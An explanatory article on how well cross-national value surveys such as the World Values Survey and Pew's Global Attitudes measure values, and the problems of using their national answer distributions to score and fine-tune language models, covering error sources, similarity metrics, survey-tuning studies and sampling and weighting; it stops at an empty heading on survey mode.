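# Validity problems of cross-national value surveys as targets for aligning AI

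## Value surveys and what makes them valid

In a cross-national value survey, interviewers ask samples of people in many countries the same questions about family, religion, politics and morality. Social scientists began these surveys to compare societies and track how their values change over decades. AI researchers now also put the questions to language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and score each model by how closely its answers resemble those of a country's respondents. Some then train models to increase the resemblance. The survey they use most often is the World Values Survey, as Wightman, Bied and De Bie observe in *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026). A model that gives similar answers matches a country's values only to the extent that the answers measure those values, and survey researchers have argued for decades about how well they do.

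### The main surveys

The World Values Survey (WVS) grew out of the European Values Study (EVS). Ronald Inglehart, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, started it in 1981, according to the WVS data record, and it has since reached more than 120 societies. The World Values Survey Association in Stockholm coordinates the work, according to the European University Institute's data guide, *World Values Survey*. Each country's team is responsible for funding its own fieldwork, according to a call for new investigators (World Values Survey, 2025). The questionnaire for Wave 7, the most recent complete wave, covers topics including child-rearing, trust, corruption, migration, religion, elections and forms of government.

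The European Values Study (EVS) surveys representative samples of resident adults across Europe, using a core questionnaire that dates from 1981 (European Values Study, *Surveys EVS*). Since 2017, the EVS and the World Values Survey (WVS) have divided countries between them and shared a core set of questions. GESIS, a social-science institute in Cologne, archives the European data and publishes the combined file. Ten countries, including Germany and Russia, took part in both surveys (GESIS, *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*).

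The larger Integrated Values Survey (IVS) merges every wave of the World Values Survey and the European Values Study since 1981. Its two archives both report 666,907 interviews but give different numbers of countries. GESIS's *Integrated Values Surveys 1981-2022* gives 118, while World Values Survey's *WVS/EVS trend 1981-2022* (2024) gives 120 in its table and 115 in the text above it. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, turned survey answers into training examples for language models and named the IVS as their source, but the 156,658 people and 92 countries they report are those of the joint 2017–2022 file.

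Pew Research Center, a polling organisation in Washington, asks more about current affairs than about values in the narrow sense. It hired Gallup, Langer Research Associates and Social Research Centre to direct interviews for its spring 2026 Global Attitudes survey (Pew Research Center, *Methodology*, 2026). Topics that year included the effects of AI on jobs and of social media on democracy (Pew Research Center, *Social media and democracy around the world*). Some Pew questions concern morals. When Pew asked people in 25 countries to rate the morality and ethics of their fellow citizens, Americans were the most likely to choose "somewhat" or "very" bad (Cooperman, 2026, *Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad*).

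A European research consortium has run the European Social Survey (ESS) since 2002, interviewing people aged 15 and over. The survey includes 21 short portraits of fictional people. Respondents indicate how much each person is like them, and researchers infer respondents' basic values from the answers.

| Survey | Fieldwork | Countries and territories | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| WVS Wave 7 | 2017–2022 | 66 | 97,220 |
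| EVS, fifth wave | 2017–2021 | 36 | 59,438 |
| Joint EVS/WVS file | 2017–2022 | 92 | 156,658 |
| IVS (all waves merged) | 1981–2022 | 118 by GESIS's count | 666,907 |
| Pew Global Attitudes, spring 2026 | 2026 | 37 for the AI questions | 5,119 and 3,488 in two US samples |
| ESS Round 11 | 2023–2024 | 30 | 50,116 |

World Values Survey (WVS) teams began Wave 8 in January 2024, starting in Canada and Thailand, and aim to cover more than 80 countries. National investigators see the new data before the public does, and the WVS news page listed no public release as of May 2026. Wave 7 therefore remains the newest WVS wave that outsiders can use. It closed with a final update in April 2024, according to European Values Study's *New dataset versions*. Interviewers collected the American answers in April and May 2017 and worked in India in June and July 2023, after the wave's official end. A developer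 who uses this file in late 2026 to tune a model to "American values" is using answers more than nine years old.

### Items and national distributions

An item is one survey question with its answer options. The best-known items in the World Values Survey (WVS) belong to a group of 19 about what is "justifiable". According to the Wave 7 master questionnaire, the interviewer shows a card numbered from 1 ("never justifiable") to 10 ("always justifiable"), reads out each action and asks whether it "can always be justified, never be justified, or something in between". The item on homosexuality comes between those on accepting a bribe and prostitution. Only the two ends of the scale are labeled, so each respondent decides what a 4 means.

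The trust item instead asks respondents to choose between saying that "most people can be trusted" and that one needs to be "very careful". The child-rearing item asks them to pick up to five qualities from a list of eleven, including obedience, independence and tolerance. A parent who leaves out tolerance may still value it a good deal but rank five other qualities higher.

The national distribution of an item is the share of a country's respondents who chose each option. The item on homosexuality has ten shares that add up to 100%, and they can be very uneven. When WVS interviewers asked it in Wave 2, in the early 1990s, 70.3% of 23,527 people chose 1 and only 4.2% chose 2, according to *Justifiable* (2021), an entry in the catalogue of the International Household Survey Network (IHSN). That count pools all the countries in the wave, so it isn't a national distribution, but it shows how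 little an average might reveal. Combining options also loses information. Our World in Data's *Share of people who think homosexuality is never or rarely justified* (2025) adds up the answers from 1 to 4, so a country where everyone chose 1 and a country where everyone chose 4 would both score 100%. "Rarely" is the publisher's word, since the card has no such label.

The wording has also changed. Interviewers asked about "statements" in Wave 2 and about "actions" in Wave 5, as IHSN's Wave 5 entry shows. Calling homosexuality an action invites respondents to judge conduct. It is unclear how much this one word shifts the answers, but the merged file contains both versions.

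### Reliability and validity

The item on homosexuality is meant to measure a construct, such as tolerance or moral approval, that nobody can observe directly. The European Social Survey's *ESS Round 8 Question Design Template* (2023) states the concept first, as "Attitudes toward homosexuality", and then gives the existing item, which asks how far people agree that gay men and lesbians should be "free to live their own life as they wish". A devout respondent could sincerely agree strongly with that and still sincerely choose 1 on the WVS card, and a model that learned only one of these answers would misrepresent this person. Because a question can differ from the concept behind it, the European Social Survey's *ESS Round 11 Source Questionnaire* (2024) gives translators notes on the concept, which interviewers never see.

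Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurement gives the same result. If a respondent chooses 3 today and 7 next week without a change of mind, the item is unreliable. In the simplest model, an answer is the person's value plus noise that is unrelated to it, and reliability is the variance of the values divided by the variance of the answers. Suppose the values in a country have a standard deviation of 2 points and the noise has one of 1.5. The answers then have a variance of 4 + 2.25 = 6.25 and a standard deviation of 2.5, and reliability is 4 / 6.25 = 0.64. The noise doesn't change the average, but it raises the standard deviation by half a point, and a larger sample would only measure this inflated spread more precisely. Training an AI model on the whole distribution therefore trains it partly on noise.

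Validity is the degree to which a measure captures its construct and supports the use people make of it. A highly reliable item can have little validity, for instance if everyone gives the same safe answer each time. An item may also be valid for one use but not another. It may be good enough to show that disapproval of divorce fell over thirty years and still be a poor guide to what a chatbot should tell someone who is thinking of leaving a marriage. Agarwal and colleagues considered whether questions suited their intended use when they dropped 18 of their 59 groups of questions. They wanted only views about what people ought to do, and those groups recorded perceptions, such as whether elections are fair, or habits, such as attendance at religious services.

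### Random and systematic error

Even a perfect survey question would give slightly different results from one sample to the next, because chance decides who is sampled. This random sampling error shrinks as the sample grows, and halving it takes four times as many people. For a simple random sample of n people, the 95% margin of error on a share near one half is 1.96 × √(0.25 / n). Agarwal and colleagues put a typical WVS or EVS national sample at 1,200 people or more, which gives a margin of about 2.8 percentage points or less. The version of PLURAL that they released has 100 respondents per country, which gives 9.8 points, though matching the sample to each country by sex, age and education should reduce that a little.

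Systematic error pushes answers in one direction, and adding respondents does not reduce it. A survey can therefore have a small margin of error and still be far off, as Pew's American figures for 2026 illustrate. The larger of its two samples had 5,119 people and a margin of 1.6 points. Of the panel members invited to that survey, 87% took part, but the cumulative response rate is 3% once Pew counts everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it. The resulting error depends on how the missing 97% differ from the rest. If the two groups stood 5 points apart on some item after weighting, the estimate would be off by 0.97 × 5, or about 4.9 points, three times the published margin. If they did not differ, the low response rate would cause no error. The published margin would be 1.6 points in both cases.

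### Six steps to an answer

Selection is only the first place where systematic error enters. Roger Tourangeau, Lance Rips and Kenneth Rasinski, in *The Psychology of Survey Response* (2000), divided a respondent's work into understanding the question, retrieving what bears on it, judging and responding. For comparisons between countries it helps to put selection in front and to split the later stages more finely:

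1. **Selection.** Survey staff draw a person from the population, and the person agrees to take part.
2. **Understanding.** The respondent works out what the question means. WVS interviewers must read every item word for word and may not explain it, so someone who wonders whether "homosexuality" means a feeling or an act gets no help.
3. **Opinion.** The respondent finds an opinion or makes one up on the spot. Interviewers accept "hard to say" but never offer it.
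4. **Standard.** The respondent judges the matter against something, such as the law, a religious teaching or what the neighbours do. Another WVS item asks how important God is in one's life, from 1 to 10, and the answer may depend on how devout everyone else is.
5. **Editing.** The respondent considers who is listening. Interviewers explain that no answer is right or wrong and promise confidentiality, but in most WVS countries they are still strangers sitting face to face with the respondent.
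6. **Scale.** The respondent turns the judgement into a number. Two people with the same view may say 1 and 3 because one of them avoids the ends of scales.

The observed answer is then the value plus an error from each step:

observed answer = value + e(selection) + e(understanding) + e(opinion) + e(standard) + e(editing) + e(scale)

The selection term is zero for a single person and appears only when respondents are used to represent their country. The later sections describe how developers train and score models on these data, then discuss the errors in this order. The sum is a simplification because errors can affect one another, and because a respondent who had no opinion before the interview has no value for the errors to distort.

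Each term has a part that varies at random from person to person and a part that the people of a country share. As the sample grows, the random part shrinks in the national average, but the shared part remains. A shared error cancels out of a comparison between two countries if it is the same size in both. If fear of disapproval lowers the answers on homosexuality by one point in each country, the gap between them is still correct, but if it lowers them by one point in the first and 0.2 in the second, the gap is wrong by 0.8. Survey researchers have formal tests meant to detect some differences of this kind.

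A bias that every country shares cancels out when countries are compared, but survey tuning trains a model to match one country's answers, so the model learns the whole bias. Even for comparisons, psychologists have long doubted that the bias is equal across countries. In *Validity Problems Comparing Values Across Cultures and Possible Solutions* (1997), an early paper on the problem, Kaiping Peng, Richard Nisbett and Nancy Wong argued that people in different cultures may read the same value term differently and rate themselves against different groups. Surveying more people would not reduce either error.

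## How language models are trained and scored on national survey answers

How much these errors matter depends on why researchers match a model's answers to a country's. Some audit a model by comparing its answers with those of many countries to see whose opinions its output resembles. Some simulate respondents so that a polling organisation can try out a questionnaire on a model before paying for interviews. Others want to set how an assistant behaves, so that its advice to a user in Brazil reflects values common in Brazil.

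Suppose that people in some country hide their real views on homosexuality from interviewers. A model built to simulate survey responses is correct if it predicts their evasive answers, because the next survey will probably collect the same ones. An auditor can correctly report which country's answers a model resembles, but would be wrong to call those answers the country's values. An assistant trained on the answers would give people advice based on a view that many of the respondents who reported it don't hold.

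### Scoring a model with GlobalOpinionQA

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, assembled 2,556 multiple-choice questions into a set that they named GlobalOpinionQA. Pew's Global Attitudes surveys supplied 2,203 of them and WVS Wave 7 the other 353, so the set leans heavily towards current affairs. They put the questions to one chatbot model of Anthropic, the company where they worked. For each question they recorded the probability that the model gave to each option, and compared these probabilities with the national distribution. The similarity between a model m and a country c is the average over all n questions:

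S(m, c) = (1/n) × Σ [1 − JS distance(P_m, P_c)]

JS stands for Jensen-Shannon, a measure that builds on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same options,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) × log(P(i) / Q(i))

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(P‖Q), is zero when the distributions P and Q are identical, and it grows without limit as Q approaches zero on an option that P includes. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence stays finite because it compares both distributions with their midpoint M. It equals ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), and the JS distance is its square root. With logarithms to base 2, both run from 0 to 1. If a country splits 60–40 on a question and a model splits 90–10, the JS divergence is 0.09 and the JS distance is 0.30, so the similarity is 0.91 if the researcher subtracts the divergence from 1 and 0.70 if the researcher subtracts the distance.

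*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) explains that neither version takes account of the order of the options. If everyone in a country chose 1 on the ten-point "justifiable" card, a model that always answered 2 and a model that always answered 10 would both get a similarity of zero. Czolgowski and Iyasele therefore use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. Divided by its maximum of 9, the distance would be 0.11 for the model that answers 2 and 1 for the model that answers 10.

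Durmus and colleagues found that the Anthropic model's answers were most similar to those of the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When they asked the model how someone from a named country would respond, its answers became more similar to that country's, but sometimes by caricaturing them. About 31% of Russians told Pew that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, and 42.1% said it is acceptable. Asked to answer as a Russian, the model assigned a probability of 73.9% to "unacceptable" and 0.5% to "acceptable".

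Durmus and colleagues cautioned that the surveys were not designed for language models, which limits the construct validity of the questions when a model answers them. A person's answer about trust draws on years of dealing with neighbours and strangers, and it is unclear what the same answer measures in a model without that experience. They also acknowledged that averaging responses within a country hides disagreement there. They aimed only to measure which opinions a model over- or under-represents, and made no claim about how well any country ought to be represented.

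A model can also score high on similarity to a country because both spread their answers evenly over the options. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) compares reading the probabilities a model gives each option, as Durmus and colleagues did, with asking the model what percentage of people would choose each. When OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct stated percentages with no country in the prompt, Mongolia ranked second of 66 countries and regions in similarity to the model. Mongolian respondents and the model had both spread their answers almost evenly, so the ranking is little evidence that the model reflects Mongolian values.

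*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) audits four newer models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B) with 101 WVS questions, testing whether naming a country moves their answers towards that country's survey answers. Models often give neutral replies to direct survey questions, so *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) rewrites WVS items as dilemmas with two options, such as a decision about religion in a workplace.

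### Training on national distributions

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, went from scoring to survey tuning. They took 259 questions from WVS Wave 7 and 65 countries, removed refusals and similar answers, and turned each pair of country and question into one training example. One row reads as follows:

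| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Instruction | How would someone from Andorra answer the following question |
| Question | How interested would you say you are in politics? |
| Options | (A) Very, (B) Somewhat, (C) Not very, (D) Not at all interested |
| Target | A 15.16%, B 29.02%, C 28.31%, D 27.51% |

The prompt ends just where the letter of the answer must follow. A language model produces text in small pieces, or tokens, and computes a score z for every candidate. Cao and colleagues keep only the scores of the option letters and turn them into probabilities, P_model(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j). The training loss is the KL divergence from the human distribution to these probabilities:

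Loss = Σ P_human(i) × log(P_human(i) / P_model(i))

For the Andorran row, a model that gave each option 25% would have a loss of about 0.03 (in natural logarithms). A model that gave B 85% and the others 5% each would have a loss of about 0.82, even though B is the most common answer. Training adjusts the model to lower the loss across 6,841 such rows. The loss reaches zero only when the model exactly reproduces the survey's percentages, regardless of what produced them.

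Cao and colleagues trained models on answers to 150 questions from 46 countries, then tested them on held-out countries and questions. They used the 35 questions on religion and ethics, the closest the survey comes to moral values, for validation, so the test scores don't include them. The scores below are averages for Llama3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. A score of 1 would be a perfect match.

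| | Right country in the prompt | Random country in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before survey tuning | 0.613 | 0.599 |
| After survey tuning | 0.823 | 0.786 |

With the correct country in each test prompt, training raised the model's score from 0.613 to 0.823. When the researchers replaced each country with one drawn at random, the trained model still scored 0.786, so about 82% of the gain doesn't depend on naming the right country. Across the seven models they trained, this share ranges from about half to 90%. The paper's text reports that the swap lowered scores by an average of 16.7%, but the tabulated scores fall by only 0.015 to 0.037.

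Part of the explanation is probably that instruction-tuned models tend to put most of their probability on one option, while people's answers in nearly every country are spread over several. A model that learns to spread its answers will score better against almost any population. The base version of the same Llama model, which had no instruction training, scored 0.765 before survey tuning and 0.812 after it. Countries also resemble one another on many questions, so a randomly drawn country's answers may not be very wrong.

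Some of the gain is specific to countries. On questions the model had seen in training, asked about countries it had not seen, naming the right country instead of another raised the score by 0.055 to 0.057. On new questions it raised the score by only 0.020 to 0.032, a modest gain for anyone who hopes a model can predict a country's values on matters not covered by surveys there. The trained model also improved on the separate Pew questions, from 0.617 to 0.767 for one group of ten countries, but Cao and colleagues report no country swap for that test. Their scores are also hard to compare with those from GlobalOpinionQA, because they describe their measure as the JS divergence, while Durmus and colleagues used the JS distance.

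Cao and colleagues present their training method as a way to simulate surveys. They say their study can't show whether such training makes a general-purpose assistant less biased, and they advise caution even about simulating surveys with models of this quality. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) still uses their method as a baseline and GlobalOpinionQA as its benchmark.

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, applied the same loss to groups within the United States. Their dataset, SubPOP, contains 3,362 questions from American surveys, so the results are evidence about the method but not about national comparisons. They put the human distribution first in the formula so that the loss is large whenever the model gives little probability to an option people often choose, which pushes the model to cover every common answer. For Llama-3-70B,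 the Wasserstein distance on test questions fell from 0.138 to 0.094. Two random draws of human respondents from the same group differ by about 0.031, so most of the remaining error comes from the model.

Suh and colleagues also tested whether the group named in the prompt affects the predictions. After training, the model predicted a group's answers less well when the prompt named a group with a very different level of education, a pattern similar to the differences between the human groups. The model did not show this pattern before training. The researchers propose using simulated answers for pilot tests and for deciding which groups to sample more heavily, and say that these shouldn't replace human participants.

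### Turning answers into advice: PLURAL

People rarely ask an assistant to fill in a questionnaire, and a model trained only to produce option letters might give the same advice as it did before training. Agarwal and colleagues therefore turned survey answers into conversations. To build their PLURAL dataset, they took 100 respondents from each of 20 countries and dropped 18 of the 59 question groups. Two of the researchers independently labeled each group and agreed on 79.7% of them. The team kept the 35 groups that at least one of the two had labeled as views about how people ought to live, including some that the other had labeled differently, and restored 6 more after a review, for a total of 41.

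For each person and each of these groups, one of three language models received the person's demographic profile and answers. It invented five situations in which such a person might ask for advice and, for each, wrote one reply in line with the survey answers and one contrasting reply. A second step expanded both replies to the length that users expect of an assistant. Five situations for 41 groups and 2,000 people would make 410,000 examples, but Agarwal and colleagues give the total as about 500,000.

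In one example, based on the survey answer of a Brazilian woman in her fifties, a worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike after two accidents in a month. The preferred reply advises her to stay out and report the danger through official channels, while the other tells her that there is strength in numbers. The language model was instructed to take sides, and it made up the accidents, the channels and the arguments. The researchers checked 50 examples by hand and judged 98% faithful to the survey answers. They were checking whether the advice matched the answer, not whether the answer was a good measure of what the respondent valued.

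Agarwal and colleagues then trained a separate version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each of five countries by direct preference optimization (DPO). This method trains a model on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one not, and needs no separate model to grade the replies. It compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original. Let Δ be the log-probability of a reply under the model in training minus its log-probability under the copy. The loss for one pair is

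Loss = −log σ(β × [Δ(preferred) − Δ(dispreferred)])

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the training keeps the model close to the original. At the start both Δ are zero and the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.1, the value in this study, raising the preferred reply by 5 and lowering the other by 5 brings the loss down to 0.31. Unlike the KL loss of Cao and colleagues, this formula contains no national distribution. The country enters only through the mix of people whose answers produced the pairs, and the training objective doesn't require the model's replies to keep the proportions of that mix.

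For an automated test, Agarwal and colleagues used GLOBE, a study that scored 62 societies on nine cultural dimensions from the answers of some 17,300 middle managers. GLOBE's national scores also have critics. Each model answered 900 dilemmas, and GPT-5 Mini rated every answer from 1 to 7. The average gap between the model's scores and the country's fell by 15.7% for Japan and 27.7% for India (from 1.304 points to 0.943), with Brazil, Malaysia and Zimbabwe in between. GPT-5 Mini was also one of the three models that wrote the training data, so its ratings and that data may reflect the same interpretation of traits such as assertiveness.

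The survey answers seem to help. Training on Indian examples based on survey answers reduced the gap by 18.1%, while the same number of examples generated from invented personas without survey answers reduced it by 7.0%. It is less certain that what the models learned was specific to each country. The five trained models kept only about 18% of the differences between the countries' profiles. Much of the change must therefore have been common to all five, which is similar to the result of the country swap.

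In a second test, 176 people recruited online compared pairs of replies without knowing which model had written them, and answered the question "Which response is more typical of values commonly held in [Country]?" The probability that they chose the trained model over the untrained one was 0.72 in India, 0.71 in Japan and 0.58 in Brazil, though the Brazilian result could be due to chance. The 36 prompts were those on which the two models' automated scores differed most, so the preference would probably be weaker on ordinary requests. Of the 143 evaluators in India and Brazil, 110 were men and 93 were under 30. The evaluators were also judging the reputation of their country's values, which can differ from the values themselves. One Japanese evaluator remarked that Japanese society prizes harmony but that individual expression mattered more to them personally.

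PLURAL is meant for setting how an assistant behaves, but Agarwal and colleagues claim only that a model can learn a signal from the data. They don't say that an assistant should follow its user's national average by default. They also keep the answers as given, so if a respondent said that bribery is justifiable or that men have more right to a job than women, the dataset contains advice arguing for that view.

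### Other survey-tuned models

Several other projects from 2025 and 2026 tune models on the WVS, using different data from it. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), a study of simulation, trained a Qwen model on up to 100,000 individual answers from 12 countries, each with a description of the respondent, and compared three training methods. In ordinary supervised training, individual answers give the model nearly the same target as percentages do. The average of −log P_model over all respondents with the same prompt equals the KL divergence plus a constant, so the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the shares in that group.

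Czolgowski and Iyasele instead trained on the most common answer of each demographic group. For the Andorran row, this would teach a model to answer B, which 71% of Andorrans didn't choose. They trained the Polish model Bielik-11B on the answers of the five American groups it had matched worst, leaving out all questions about religion, and then tested it on the importance of God in one's life. The distance for those five groups fell by 16.8%, but elderly Chinese groups became the worst matched. Czolgowski and Iyasele propose that developers use the procedure to check models for bias before release and use tuning to correct it.

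*Reasoning Shapes Alignment* (2025) trains models on written reasoning along with the survey answers. The prompt tells the model that it is a real person with a given country's cultural background and asks it to answer honestly by its own values. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) studies whether a closer cultural match reduces diversity. It uses supervised training on WVS answers, with test questions held back and every prompt in English. The review *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) lists further methods that researchers evaluate against national survey distributions, including Modular Pluralism, VITAL and GDPO. For GDPO, the review classifies each country's distribution as the target itself.

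## Sampling, survey mode and urban bias

Researchers who tune models on national distributions mostly trust the samples behind them. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) credits the WVS's stratified random sampling with avoiding a bias towards Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic ("WEIRD") respondents. *Aligned but Flattened* describes Wave 7 as "a globally representative sample" and then uses 80 respondents from each of 14 countries, which would give a margin of error of 11 points for each country even if the sampling were perfect. National teams decide how to find respondents and record their methods in technical reports. Some of their samples are very good, but others leave out whole provinces.

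### How a survey team finds its respondents

A sampling frame is the list from which a survey team draws its sample, such as a census or an electoral roll. Lupu and Michelitch (2018), in *Advances in Survey Methods for the Developing World*, warn that census data in poorer countries may be unreliable or outdated. Teams there rarely have a usable list of individual adults, so they sample places first and people last, a design that survey researchers call a multistage cluster sample. The WVS team in Myanmar, which planned 1,200 interviews for early 2020, worked from the 2014 census, according to the country report in World Values Survey's *Wave 7* documentation. It proceeded in four stages:

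1. The team drew 37 townships at random, giving larger ones a larger chance.
2. Within these it drew 30 urban wards and 70 rural village tracts, in line with the population, and took the main village of each tract.
3. Interviewers started from a landmark, such as a school or a pagoda, and followed a fixed route, stopping at every third household.
4. In each household they used a Kish grid, a table that picks one adult at random from a list of those who live there.

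The survey could sample only the main village of any tract. Myanmar has 70,838 villages in 13,240 tracts, so more than four in five villages could never be selected. People in outlying villages probably live further from a road or a school, and the margin of error does not account for their exclusion.

Interviewing 12 people in each place saves travel. But neighbours tend to resemble one another, so a researcher learns less from 12 of them than from 12 people scattered across the country. The design effect measures this loss. It is the variance of an estimate divided by the variance that a simple random sample of the same size would give. For clusters of m people it is roughly

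design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where ρ is the correlation between neighbours' answers. If ρ is 0.1, clusters of 12 have a design effect of 2.1, which would raise Myanmar's margin from 2.8 points to 4.1. The Myanmar team stated a design effect of 1.02, but this covers only the weights, and the team itself warned that clustering makes the real margin somewhat larger. Mexico's WVS team spread 1,741 interviews over 496 polling points in all 32 federal entities, according to the World Values Survey's description of the sample. With three or four interviews at each point, the same ρ gives a design effect of only about 1.25.

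The table uses figures from Pew Research Center's *Country-Specific Methodology* (2025). Pew's published margins of error account for clustering and weighting. The effective sample size is the number of interviews divided by the design effect.

| Country | Interviews | Design effect | Margin (points) | Effective sample size | Areas outside the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 3,545 | 3.20 | 2.9 | 1,108 | Five north-eastern states, two island territories, inaccessible areas |
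| Kenya | 1,049 | 2.44 | 4.7 | 430 | Sub-locations with few people or unknown density |
| Indonesia | 1,022 | 2.23 | 4.6 | 458 | Remote or insecure regencies |
| Turkey | 1,048 | 2.10 | 4.4 | 499 | Areas hit by the 2023 earthquake |
| Nigeria | 1,037 | 1.90 | 4.2 | 546 | Adamawa, Borno, Yobe, parts of Taraba |
| Germany | 1,006 | 1.33 | 3.6 | 756 | None |

India's design effect is high partly because Pew interviewed extra people in majority-Muslim subdistricts and then gave their responses less weight. Kenya's 1,049 interviews are about as informative as 430 interviews from a simple random sample.

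### People with no chance of selection

Myanmar's WVS team covered 11 of the country's 15 states and regions, which hold 91% of the population. It left out Kachin, Kayah and Chin because they were unsafe or too small to justify the cost. It had planned to include Rakhine, but replaced it with another region towards the end of fieldwork because of war there. Ethnic minorities make up much of the population in all four, so the people left out may well differ from the rest of the country on religion and politics.

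As with Pew's American panel, the error depends on how much the people left out differ from everyone else. If the two groups differed by 30 points on some item, Myanmar's estimate would be off by 0.09 × 30 = 2.7 points, about as much as the stated margin of error. According to the World Values Survey's description of the Korean sample, South Korea's team left out the island of Jeju, which has less than 1% of the population. The same gap would shift the Korean estimate by less than 0.3 points.

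Lebanon last held a census in 1932, as Glas and Kostenko (2024) point out in *We have come a long way and we have a long way*, a comparison of surveys in Arab countries. The World Values Survey (WVS) team used a database covering 810,000 of the country's 877,000 households. According to the WVS description of the Lebanese sample, the gaps were in the southern suburbs of Beirut and the former security belt in the south. According to the same document, interviewers chose from the adults over 21 who were available when they called, although the target population began at 18, so people who were at work at the time could not be selected. Pew's interviewers choose from all the adults in a household and return, usually up to three times, for the person they have picked.

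Survey coverage of the Arab countries has improved overall. Glas and Kostenko counted the provinces where survey teams did no interviews. In the WVS, the number fell from 18 of 24 in Tunisia in 2013 to none in 2019, and from 10 of 19 in Iraq in 2013 to two in 2018, but in Lebanon it rose from none to three of nine. A province without interviews wasn't necessarily excluded, because a team may draw provinces at random and give each a chance of selection. Still, interviews in six Tunisian provinces are weak evidence about the other 18, and a developer who trains on the merged IVS file gets the old samples along with the new.

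### Substitutes and response rates

A survey team that needs 1,200 interviews also needs a rule for households where nobody answers. In Myanmar, interviewers tried a household at least three times unless someone refused, then continued along the route to a replacement. Substitution achieves the planned number of interviews, but it replaces people who are seldom at home or wary of strangers with people who are easier to reach. The interviewers also had to alternate between men and women, which amounts to a quota, a fixed number of interviews with each type of person. This balances the sexes but doesn't ensure that the men who were at home think like the men who were out.

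Substitution also makes response rates hard to interpret. Glas and Kostenko describe the WVS's response rates for Arab countries as "peculiarly high or absent", and they found that the Arab Barometer, a regional survey, reported the same rate for every country in one wave. Even accurate rates may not help much. *The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield and Konya, 2026) cites earlier reviews that found little systematic relationship between response rates and nonresponse bias.

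Lupu and Michelitch warn that interviewers may also take shortcuts. To look for invented interviews, Glas and Kostenko counted respondents whose answers matched someone else's on at least 85% of the questions. Such near-duplicates made up 5% or more of the sample in 7 of 32 Arab surveys, but removing them hardly changed the results.

### Urban and educated samples

The people who are easiest to survey tend to live in towns and have more schooling. According to Glas and Kostenko, Pew interviewed only in Cairo in the 2000s and extrapolated the results to all of Egypt. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Remote Survey Methods Brief* (2024) warns that remote recruitment also usually over-represents educated and urban people. Hadfield and Konya calculated that the Global Dialogues, an online survey of attitudes to AI, had so few rural respondents that weighting them up to their share of each country's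 population gave a sample of about 1,000 people an effective size of about 96.

Oversampling urban residents can make a minority view look like a majority one. Suppose that 60% of urban people and 30% of rural people agree with a statement, and that 35% of the population is urban. The true share who agree is 0.35 × 60 + 0.65 × 30 = 40.5%. A sample that is 70% urban gives 0.70 × 60 + 0.30 × 30 = 51%. This estimate is 10.5 points too high, almost four times the 2.8-point margin of error for 1,200 respondents.

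A sample with too many educated respondents would shift a country's answers towards Western ones. *Higher education predicts global cultural similarity to WEIRD countries* compares the beliefs, values and behaviour of more and less educated people in 95 countries, using WVS answers from 268,992 people between 2005 and 2022. More educated people were culturally closer to the English-speaking countries and Western Europe, but not to China, Russia or India, and income did not show the same pattern. The model that Durmus and colleagues tested already leaned towards Western answers, so such a sample would make the model look better matched to a non-Western country than it is.

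### What weights repair and what they cannot

A survey weight sets how much each respondent counts. Design weights correct for unequal chances of selection. If interviewers choose one adult from each household they visit, an adult who lives alone is certain to be chosen, while an adult in a household of five adults has a one-in-five chance and should count five times as much. Post-stratification weights then adjust the sample to match official population figures. Pew Research Center uses both kinds, adjusting for characteristics such as gender, age and education.

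In the invented example, each urban respondent gets a weight of 0.35 / 0.70 = 0.5 and each rural respondent one of 0.65 / 0.30 = 2.17. The weighted estimate is 40.5%, exactly right. The repair costs some precision, because a few rural people now stand in for many. If p is a group's share of the sample and q its share of the population,

design effect = Σ q² / p = 0.35² / 0.70 + 0.65² / 0.30 = 1.58

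Weighting reduces the effective sample size from 1,200 to about 758 and raises the margin of error from 2.8 to 3.6 points. This loss of precision is small compared with the 10.5-point error that weighting removes, but a developer who uses the raw answers without the weights will train on the uncorrected figure of 51%.

A survey team can repair an unbalanced sample only if it knows about the imbalance and corrects for it. Pew weighted its 2025 samples from India, Kenya and Indonesia by education and by urban or rural residence, but it weighted its Nigerian sample by neither. It also stratified the Nigerian sample by region alone. Random selection should get Nigeria's urban share right on average, but no later step corrects a draw that happens to be too urban. PLURAL matches by sex, age and education, which would reduce an urban bias only to the extent that urban and rural people differ in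 those three respects.

Weighting also depends on the rural people in the sample resembling those outside it. Suppose the interviewers in the example reached only villages near main roads, where 40% agree instead of 30%. The weighted estimate is then 0.35 × 60 + 0.65 × 40 = 47%, which is 6.5 points too high even though the weighted sample matches the census's urban and rural shares. If a group has no respondents, there is nobody to weight. According to Innovations for Poverty Action, weights have "a very limited ability" to fix the problem when the error is large or the answers are unrelated to basic demographic features. Moral and religious views can differ a great deal between people of the same age, sex and schooling, so weighting on those variables may do little to correct estimates of them.

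### Survey mode

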